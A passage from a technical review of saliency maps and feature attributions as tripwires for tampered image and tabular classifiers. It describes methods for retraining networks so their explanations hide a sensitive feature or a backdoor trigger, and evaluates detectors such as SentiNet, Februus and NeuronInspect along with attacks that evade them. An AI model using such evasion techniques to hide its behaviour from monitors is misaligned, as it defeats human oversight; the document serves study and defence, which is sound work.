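| Remove the highest-scoring pixels | 96% (0.3) | 100% (1.4) | 98% (1.3) |
| Move the centre of the map | 81% (1.8) | 67% (1.4) | 73% (2.0) |
| Swap the elephant and the fire engine | 1% and 70% (1.2) | 76% and 88% (0.2) | 4% and 0% (2.7) |

Making a map uninformative was evidently easier than making it highlight a particular wrong object. A second attribution method would have exposed some of the manipulated networks. When Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to make Grad-CAM highlight the edges, the manipulation carried over on only 6% of pictures to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network as relevance scores. Other manipulations carried over almost completely. Retraining VGG19 to swap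 the elephant and the fire engine in LRP's maps also swapped them in about 97% of Grad-CAM's maps.

SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Making its maps highlight the edges reduced VGG19's top-five accuracy by around 10%, compared with about one percentage point for the other manipulations. An ordinary accuracy test would detect a loss of that size, so SmoothGrad made evasion harder in this case. But the test covered only one network and one manipulation, and the retraining targeted the plain gradient. An adversary who targeted SmoothGrad might lose less accuracy.

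In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) did something similar with tables of personal data, retraining networks on four datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, to make a sensitive feature such as gender look unimportant. In one retrained network, the feature looked unimportant under six attribution methods at once. On a census dataset, SHAP ranked gender among the top five features for about 3,800 people before retraining and for an average of 0.1 people over ten runs afterward. For LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29.

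The predictions did change, however. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the original and retrained networks disagreed on 7% to 19% of test cases. Comparing the two networks' decisions would have revealed the change, as it would have for the classifiers disguised against SHAP.

The retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that they still used that feature. Their fairness changed in no consistent direction. Dimanov and colleagues also construct a model that ignores age but is extremely unfair to young people by several standard measures, so even an accurate attribution score of zero wouldn't establish fairness.

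### Directions in which real data do not vary

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that a model can be manipulated without changing any of its outputs on real data. Their simplest example is a lender whose score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with both features scaled to similar sizes. The data also include tax, which is always 0.4 × income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant. The lender can add any multiple of this quantity to the score without changing a decision. Adding 1,000 times the quantity makes the weights 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender looks negligible.

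Methods whose scores add up to the output do not prevent this manipulation. The income and tax contributions are enormous but almost cancel, so the total is still correct. An auditor could reveal the manipulation by changing an applicant's tax while holding income fixed, unless the model detects that the input is unrealistic.

Photographs leave much more room to change the map without changing the prediction. Real pictures occupy a thin region of all possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels mostly vary together. Training determines how the output changes along that region but constrains little how it changes in directions that lead out of it. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any target map, another model exists with identical outputs on the data and a gradient map close to the target. With scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average squared error is at most d/D,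 where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary and D is the number of values in each input. For 784-pixel pictures that varied in only 20 independent directions, the error would be at most 0.026.

The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on such a region, and it doesn't provide a way to find the other model. Anders and colleagues therefore retrained networks to approximate that model in experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their target was a map in the shape of the number 42. The resulting maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the mean squared difference in outputs was around 0.001.

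The proposed defence removes the part of each attribution that points out of the data region. In the lending example, the weights are projected onto the directions in which real applicants differ. The original and manipulated models then get the same scores, about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax. Gender again has the highest score, although tax scores slightly higher than its role in the original model justifies. For images, the projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike, and projected maps remained considerably more robust than unprojected ones when the attacker targeted them directly.

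The hard part is finding the directions. For images of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues could estimate them from each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. The CIFAR-10 images differed too much for this, so they trained another network to learn the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe doing the same for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

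Projection also has a drawback specific to tripwires. It may discard the part of the gradient that responds to a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, because clean photographs don't contain it. The resulting map could be harder to manipulate but less likely to reveal the trigger.

Later researchers tried to make the networks less fragile. Baniecki and Biecek describe several training methods that penalise a network when its attributions differ between nearby inputs, some of which require considerable computation. Other methods can certify that no manipulated explanation exists within a given set of inputs or model weights. Such training helps an operator whose adversary controls only the input, but it offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can skip it.

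Rieger and Hansen propose a simpler defence, which is to average the maps of several attribution methods so that an attack on one has less effect. An adaptive adversary might respond by attacking all of the averaged methods together, since Dimanov and colleagues succeeded against six methods at once. The 2023 survey found that no published defence clearly addressed backdoors that alter explanations.

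### A limit on complete and linear attributions

Even without an attacker, some attribution methods cannot guarantee an answer to simple questions about a model, such as whether the output rises or stays flat as one feature changes near a given input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline or the background average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

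The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline or background data include some values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The range of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

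Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

If the test is used as an alarm for one of the two behaviours, its lowest detection rate across models with that behaviour is no higher than its highest false alarm rate across harmless models. Flipping a coin without examining the model gives the same guarantee.

With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output at the input minus the average output over the background data. If both are 0.5, the SHAP value is zero. The output can still be flat, rising or falling near the input, because the model's outputs elsewhere can bring the average to 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this also holds with many features. For any behaviour near the input and any SHAP value, some model has both.

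Some SHAP values may still be informative despite this result, since the worst-case models may be unlike those that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

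The image results are weaker evidence against using saliency maps as tripwires than they appear, because each question concerned a single pixel. A patch-shaped trigger covers many pixels, and a map that is unreliable for each pixel could still be informative about the whole patch.

The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. In the ripple example, the change must be much smaller than 0.0003, and changes that small are rarely of interest. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking correlated features.

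Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing directly whether a model's output depends on a feature, by changing the feature many times and looking at the outputs. If the output cannot change faster than the feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a 1% response to a 5% change after five queries. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may act together. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

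### Two consequences for an alarm

An unchanged map does not prove that the model is unchanged, because an attacker who can make a network produce almost any map can make it reproduce the old network's map. The manipulation can also appear only on certain inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe a network by Viering and colleagues whose Grad-CAM maps changed only when a picture carried a particular sticker, while the predicted class stayed "otter". Noppel and colleagues built backdoors with full disguise, which change the prediction but not the map.

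A changed map does not prove that a decision has changed. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, random noise displaced most of the top pixels without changing a label, so camera noise could set off an alarm based on top pixels. If an operator runs the old and new versions of a model on the same picture, with the same settings and no random sampling, a different map shows that the model or the explanation code has changed. But comparing file checksums would show that more easily, and neither comparison identifies which decisions have changed.

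A model whose saliency map has changed may still rely on much the same parts of the picture. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps no longer highlighted the original top pixels. They altered the pixels of 10,000 pictures step by step, starting with the most important according to a saliency map, and measured how quickly the predictions deteriorated. When they followed the original map, the old and new networks' predictions deteriorated almost identically, which suggests that both networks relied on the same parts of the picture. When they followed the new map, both networks' predictions deteriorated more slowly than when they altered pixels in random order. An operator who has kept the old maps can run the same test after an alarm to check whether the model now relies on something else or only its map has changed.

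## Saliency maps tested on networks with known faults

In Heo and colleagues' networks, the saliency maps changed while most predictions stayed the same. The reverse can happen without an attacker, because some methods produce nearly the same map after a network has lost everything it learned. Several research groups have measured such failures by making a known change to a network and checking whether its attributions reflect it.

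### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned remains. The other retrains the network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. The retrained network can memorise more than 95% of its training labels but does no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot in either test.

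"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and ran both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map.

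This appears to disqualify such maps as a way to detect tampering. If the map of a bird looks much the same after every weight is replaced, there is little reason to expect the smaller changes that insert a backdoor to alter it noticeably. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why this happens. In a random network with one hidden layer of many units, each unit has a weight vector w that points in a random direction and an output weight v with a random sign. A ReLU unit is active only if its w points to the same side as the picture x. The gradient is the sum of v · w over the active units. About half of these terms have a negative v and point away from x, so the terms largely cancel and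 leave noise. Guided Backprop drops the terms with a negative v. The remaining vectors all point partly towards x and their sideways parts cancel, so the sum is nearly proportional to x and the map closely resembles the picture. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a family of methods that discard negative terms, including one version of LRP.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Black pixels match a black baseline, so they score zero whatever the network does, and the outline of a white digit on a black background always shows.

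An alarm that uses integrated gradients should therefore compare signed scores, because averaging absolute scores, a natural way to track drift, could discard the part that changed. Relying only on visual inspection is also risky, because an analyst could mistake maps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones, as Adebayo and colleagues warn.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

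Later researchers accepted the principle of these tests but disputed some of the conclusions. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report that Sundararajan and Taly got integrated gradients to pass by keeping the signs of the attributions. Other groups found that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task and the network.

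Binder and colleagues' own first objection concerns the score. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after randomisation by their structural similarity (SSIM). For a patch of two maps A and B, this is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the average score in each patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the second factor tiny. A method that printed random numbers would thus get an excellent result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why they did so well.

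The ranking also conflicts with the results of a different kind of test. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how quickly the confidence of three networks fell. By this measure, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP were substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients at finding regions that mattered.

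Their other objection is that an unchanged map can be correct. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed much the same. Even without skip connections, units that were very active before randomisation tend to dominate afterwards. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of equal size, their formula gives only about a 3% chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to a unit in the next layer.

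Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. The current view is roughly the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient and still lists Guided Backprop as having failed them.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods that score features by removing them, such as SHAP, reliably pass these tests. It also gives a mathematical bound which suggests that a small change to the model should change these attributions only slightly. Harmless updates should therefore cause few false alarms, but a tripwire could miss a backdoor that hardly affects the outputs on the inputs the method tries, because the scores should hardly change either.

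### Finding planted triggers

No saboteur would randomise a network's weights, because the network would stop working. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, came closer to real tampering by planting backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet. Half of them responded to a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half each had eight triggers, which differed in colour, shape or texture and each led to a different label.

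Lin and colleagues added the triggers to 100 test pictures, computed maps with seven methods, and had software draw a box around the most prominent region of each map. They graded the boxes mainly by overlap and recovery rate. Overlap is the area the box shares with the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover. For example, two squares 40 pixels wide, offset sideways by 10 pixels, have an overlap of 0.6. The recovery rate is the share of pictures that get their correct label back when pixels from the original picture replace everything inside the box.

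The table averages their figures over the 18 networks with a grey square. Occlusion slides a covering window over the picture and records how much the output changes. Feature ablation does the same with fixed groups of pixels.

| Method | Average overlap | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 74% |
| Guided Backprop | 0.49 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
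| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |

No method was best on every network. LIME recovered the most labels, but its recovery rate fell from 94% for the smallest squares to 67% for the largest. On the networks with eight triggers, it recovered 97% of the labels with an average overlap of only 0.34, which suggests that its boxes included much besides the trigger. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a bright yellow square made a network label a harvester as a tench (a fish), and the map highlighted the hay.

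In another example, the box covered almost the entire trigger, but the few trigger pixels left uncovered were enough to keep the network predicting the wrong label. Feature ablation was slow, taking more than 75 seconds per map on VGG-16, far longer than the gradient methods.

Lin and colleagues did not compare the methods with a simple baseline. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used an edge detector as a baseline in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted four patch triggers in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch was 64 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, and its borders were blurred so that the network would not simply learn to respond to a sharp edge. In the ResNet-50, the triggers worked on 92% to 98% of pictures.

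They computed maps with 16 methods on 100 pictures that contained a trigger. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that had ones on the patch and zeros elsewhere. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation and two others beat it modestly on average. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, did not.

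Occlusion came first in Casper and colleagues' benchmark but had the lowest average recovery rate on Lin and colleagues' grey squares. On Lin and colleagues' networks with eight small triggers, it recovered 87% of the labels, second only to LIME. Position and size may explain why the squares were harder. Lin and colleagues found that occlusion worked much better on triggers in a fixed corner than on randomly placed ones, because its window moves in fixed steps. For 60-pixel squares at random positions, its recovery rate was 9% on VGG-16 and 15% on ResNet-50. Casper and colleagues note that it struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. An operator could choose a better window for a known trigger, but doesn't know the size or position of an unknown one.

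Both benchmarks treat the trigger as the correct answer. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) question this in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, arguing that Lin and colleagues did not ensure that the trigger alone caused the change of label. If the rest of the picture contributed, a map that highlights some of it may be right. Yang and colleagues' own benchmark still uses backdoors, but it replaces parts of the triggered picture with the clean original in the order given by the map.

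### Faults that the user doesn't know about

In these benchmarks, the graders knew what the trigger looked like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the user doesn't know. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. They trained the faulty networks on data in which one class was correlated with an irrelevant signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

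To confirm the fault, they added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the linked class, and as sound if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% switched. Anyone who already suspects the hospital tag can test for it directly this way, without attributions, so maps would be most valuable for faults that nobody suspects.

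When a tag was in the picture, the maps of faulty networks highlighted it, but the maps of sound networks often did too. The table shows the structural similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. In each cell, the first figure is for faulty networks and the second is for sound ones.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
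| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in sound networks than in faulty ones. An alarm triggered by any map that highlights a suspicious object would therefore often flag a network that doesn't rely on the object. Guided Backprop was the best at highlighting the tag in faulty networks, but for every task it also had the highest or joint-highest similarity in sound ones.

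A blurred background was much harder to detect. Even in networks that relied on it, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. Blur affects a region and leaves no object for a map to single out, much like the sepia tone that LIME cannot reveal.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only predictions. Among participants not warned about possible faults, the median rating of faulty networks was 3 with the maps and 4 without. The maps made people somewhat warier but did not lead them to reject the network. Among participants who were warned, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3. The median was 2 only among warned participants who used TCAV, which measures a network's reliance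 on a concept that the user defines with example pictures.

### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that such similarity scores are hard to interpret. They applied the same measure to artificial heat maps, and random noise scored 0.965 for agreement with the known fault, against 1.000 for a perfect map. Scores that compare networks are also hard to interpret. On hand X-rays without a tag, the gradient maps of faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.37. To judge whether that is low enough to suggest a fault, one would need to know how similar the maps of two sound networks are, and none of Adebayo and colleagues' measures covers this.

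Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human observer with a classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They computed explanations for 70 networks of each kind and trained the classifier to tell which kind of network each explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing would get 50%.

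The idea comes from information theory. If faulty and sound networks are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach is

loss = 1 − D

in bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers seldom came close enough to this optimum for the loss to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

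With integrated gradients on dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, accuracy was 80% for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise. On 3dshapes, which contains rendered solid objects, it was between 99% and 100%. Most surprisingly, accuracy was still 59% to 69% on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes for pictures that contained no artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Yet Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the fault in the 3dshapes maps.

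This result is compatible with the failure of the human participants. Cardozo and colleagues showed that the maps contain a signal, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that people who don't know what to look for cannot reliably use it. The classifier had, in effect, been given that information, because it was trained on 140 labelled networks with and without the same artefact that it later had to recognise. An operator worried about an unknown backdoor has no such collection. An operator who could build one would already know the trigger, and could add it to some pictures and check the output instead.

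The simple datasets also limit what one can infer. On small pictures of a few shapes, networks without the fault may produce very uniform maps, which would make any deviation easy to learn. The classifier may also have used other differences between the two training procedures besides reliance on the artefact.

### Comparing a suspect with normal networks

An alarm for unknown faults needs a rule that works without examples of the fault. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested one that needs only examples of normal networks. They trained 12 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with identical settings and different random starting points. For any suspect network, they compared its map of a picture with the 12 normal maps of the same picture and computed

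anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect's map to the normal maps) / (average distance between the normal maps)

A score well above 1 means the suspect differs from normal networks by more than they differ from each other. The test averaged the scores over 50 ordinary pictures and flagged a suspect if it scored higher than all 12 normal networks. By symmetry, a thirteenth normal network would have roughly a one in 13 chance of scoring highest, so the false alarm rate should be about 8%.

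They tried the rule on 24 abnormal networks. It caught nearly all of those whose unusual training had noticeably reduced their accuracy, but an ordinary accuracy test would have caught most of these too. The table shows the results for the subtler faults. The networks in the second column were trained on pictures with the number of the correct class printed in the corner. Caricatures are a different kind of visualisation, in which software generates a picture that activates one layer of the network in the same way as the original picture.

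| Method | Backdoor | Printed class number | One class missing from training | Trained on blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

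Some ordinary pictures revealed a backdoor, even though the backdoored networks lost at most one percentage point of accuracy. But no method was reliable across all the faults, so an operator who doesn't know the fault can't tell which method to trust.

Guided Backprop caught more backdoors than the other three attribution methods, despite having failed the randomisation tests. This may be because the anomaly score is relative, so even a slight change can stand out if a method's maps hardly vary between normal networks. A method's value for a tripwire would then depend on how large the change is compared with that variation, which the randomisation tests do not measure.

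Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher on the inputs that triggered the abnormal behaviour. The four attribution methods achieved AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 for the backdoors, 0.40 to 0.81 for missing classes, and 0.42 to 0.85 for the printed numbers. Caricatures, which had detected every backdoored network, were often close to chance at identifying the triggered images.

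The backdoor figures are far better than Lin and colleagues' results would suggest. Denain and Steinhardt point out that Lin and colleagues used more sophisticated attacks, but the tests also judge the maps differently. Lin and colleagues graded each map on its own, although a sound network's map may also highlight a conspicuous patch. Denain and Steinhardt compared the suspect network's map with normal networks' maps of the same triggered picture, which removes whatever the maps have in common. However, this comparison requires a dozen normally trained networks of the same design, which a customer who outsourced the training of one network is unlikely to have.

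## SentiNet: using saliency maps to catch backdoor triggers

SentiNet, the detector that Chou and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks each picture as it arrives and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger. It needs the suspect network, access to its gradients and about 100 clean pictures, but not a dozen normal networks for comparison. A heat map with one bright spot is weak evidence on its own, because ordinary photographs often contain conspicuous objects. SentiNet therefore cuts out the bright spot, pastes it onto other pictures and checks whether the network's labels for them change too.

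### From a heat map to an experiment

Suppose the network labels a picture "speed limit". SentiNet first looks for other classes that the picture might contain. It divides the picture into segments, runs the network on each segment and keeps the two most confident predictions other than "speed limit".

SentiNet then computes a coarse Grad-CAM heat map for "speed limit" and keeps the pixels that score above 15% of the maximum. This region can be too broad. In a face recognition network with a backdoor, it covered both the trigger and the face. SentiNet therefore also computes maps for the two alternative classes and subtracts their regions, which leaves the part that supports only "speed limit".

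SentiNet then pastes the suspect region onto each clean picture and counts how many the network now labels "speed limit". A large region can change many labels just by covering what was in the picture. To check for this, SentiNet fills the same region with random noise, pastes that onto the clean pictures and records the network's average confidence. If the confidence stays high, the region leaves enough of each picture visible, so covering alone is unlikely to explain the changed labels.

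Finally, SentiNet compares the count and the confidence with those for regions cut from clean pictures. It fits a curve through the highest counts that clean regions reach at each level of confidence, and flags the suspect region if it lies too far above the curve. The operator needs no examples of attacks to set this limit.

The following invented example uses 100 clean pictures.

| Suspect region | Share of the picture | Labels changed by the region | Average confidence with noise | Limit at that confidence | Result |
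|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 15% | 9 | 0.85 | 20 | No alarm |
| Lorry | 60% | 75 | 0.30 | 85 | No alarm |
| Yellow square | 3% | 94 | 0.95 | 12 | Alarm |

The lorry changes many labels, but the noise shows that anything of that size would disrupt the network. With a rule based only on the count, any threshold low enough to catch a weaker trigger that changed 70 labels would also flag the lorry.

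The pasting test matters because it measures how the region affects the network's outputs, whereas the map is only used to choose which region to test. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps often highlight a hospital tag even when the network ignores it. In SentiNet, such a mistake would usually be harmless, since pasting the tag onto other pictures would change few labels. Missing a real trigger is serious, because SentiNet then pastes the wrong region and the test fails to detect the backdoor.

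### Detection and false alarm rates

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two networks with backdoors and one without. They attacked the third with adversarial patches, patterns that make even an untampered network give a wrong label, in this case "toaster". The detection rates count only the pictures on which the attack worked.

| Attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Square trigger, face recognition | 99.2% | 0.3% |
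| Yellow flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| One adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.22% and an average false alarm rate of 4.64%. These averages leave out the printed patch and count the face recognition network twice, because the team tried two noise patterns on it. For backdoors alone, there is one excellent result and one mediocre one. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the stop sign network's coarser heat maps, which probably made the suspect regions include irrelevant parts of the picture.

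At 100,000 clean pictures a day, the two backdoored networks would raise about 300 and 13,100 false alarms. The lower figure is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 400 clean pictures, which is compatible with a true rate above 1%.

In the banana video, SentiNet made errors on individual frames, but a majority vote over ten frames gave the right answer throughout. A camera approaching a road sign could take a similar vote over repeated pictures of the sign if the check were fast enough. Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet could take about 2.5 seconds per picture, which they consider acceptable for face recognition but potentially impractical for driving.

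### Triggers outside the assumptions

SentiNet assumes that the trigger is small, occupies a compact region and works on almost any picture. It also needs clean test pictures and a map that marks the trigger.

Large triggers are hard to detect because they also cover much of the test pictures. In one test, patches covering more than about 35% of the picture could escape detection while still working 90% of the time. Chou and colleagues point out that a large enough photograph of a real toaster also makes the model label other pictures "toaster", so it is unclear what should count as an attack.

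A trigger that works only on certain pictures can also escape detection. If it affects only photographs of one person, and that person appears in one of the 100 clean pictures, pasting the trigger onto all 100 will change at most about one label. A tint or faint noise over the whole picture leaves no compact region to cut out. Separate patches are less of a problem, since SentiNet found both in 97.4% of the pictures that contained two.

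The map can fail even when nobody has tried to manipulate it. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM had the lowest average overlap with the grey squares. SentiNet can use an imperfect outline as long as the pasted piece contains enough of the trigger to work.

Chou and colleagues also tested adaptive adversaries, who designed patches to fool the network and evade the saliency map at the same time. The two aims conflicted, and at the best compromise the patches achieved both only about 10% of the time. A useful tripwire should force this kind of tradeoff on an attacker. But these adversaries controlled only a patch in the picture, while a dishonest supplier can change the network itself.

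### Repairing the picture instead of rejecting it

A self-driving car cannot just discard a picture of a stop sign, so *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses the saliency map to repair the picture. It removes the region that Grad-CAM marks, has a second network paint in what was probably behind it, and classifies the result. Removing the region without painting it in reduced accuracy by as much as 10%.

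Februus reduced the share of triggered pictures that produced the attacker's label from 100% to between 0% and 0.25% on four datasets of objects, road signs and faces. It took 6 to 30 milliseconds per picture. Doan and colleagues put SentiNet's time for the same task at about 23 seconds, much longer than Chou and colleagues' estimate, which assumed a faster implementation.

Februus has no pasting test, so it repairs every picture, including clean ones. On German road signs, this reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 96.78% to 95.13%. Operators can check the pictures SentiNet wrongly flags, but they get no warning when a Februus repair causes an error.

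Februus also works less well against large triggers and selective ones. When the trigger covered a quarter of a road sign picture, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because the second network had to reconstruct so much of the picture. In another test, the backdoor was meant to work only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset. Februus reduced its success rate on those photographs from 97.95% to 15.24%.

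### Scanning the whole network

Huang and colleagues object that SentiNet can find a backdoor only when a picture containing the trigger arrives, which they consider too late. Their own method, NeuronInspect, examines a network before use, using only clean pictures. Their objection is strongest where a decision can't wait for SentiNet's check. Elsewhere, SentiNet can reject the picture before anyone acts on the label.

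For every class the network can output, NeuronInspect computes heat maps on a set of clean pictures. It computes them much as Guided Backprop does. Huang and colleagues expect the attacker's target class to stand out because its maps highlight a small, compact area that stays the same from picture to picture. NeuronInspect combines these properties into one score per class and computes

anomaly index = (median score − score of the class) / (median distance of the scores from their median)

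If the median score is 10, the median distance is 1 and one class scores 6, that class has an index of 4. Huang and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The rule relies on most classes not being targets, since otherwise a target would not be an outlier.

NeuronInspect was tested on 20 road-sign networks with planted triggers of different sizes, positions and patterns. It identified the target class in all 20, with indices from 3.04 to 4.03, compared with 1.34 for a clean network. Neural Cleanse, an older method, missed five of the backdoors and named only wrong classes in two more networks. NeuronInspect also took less than a tenth of the time.

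It even detected a faint trigger spread over the whole picture, which SentiNet could not cut out, but the index of 2.24 was barely above the threshold. A clean network for handwritten digits was only slightly below the threshold, with an index of 1.77. Huang and colleagues report only one clean network per dataset, too few to estimate a false alarm rate. They also weighted the three properties differently for digits and road signs, and an operator with a new dataset and no known backdoor has no obvious way to choose these weights.

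### Backdoors that keep explanations normal

Doan and colleagues tested attackers who tried to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM while planting the backdoor. They concluded that evasion was possible, but that strong attempts made the backdoor less reliable and the network less accurate. These attempts also reduced the network's average confidence to below 20%, which would itself look suspicious.

Later work overturned that conclusion. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) tested SentiNet on backdoored networks that were also designed to keep their explanations normal. SentiNet's accuracy in separating triggered from clean inputs fell from at least 97% to at most about 66%, where 50% is chance.

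Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, reran the test and got at most 65% accuracy. With equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, this could mean a detection rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of 35%, which is useless when triggers are rare. The figure also overstates how well SentiNet would do, because it comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples of both triggered and clean inputs, while SentiNet's own rule learns only from clean ones.

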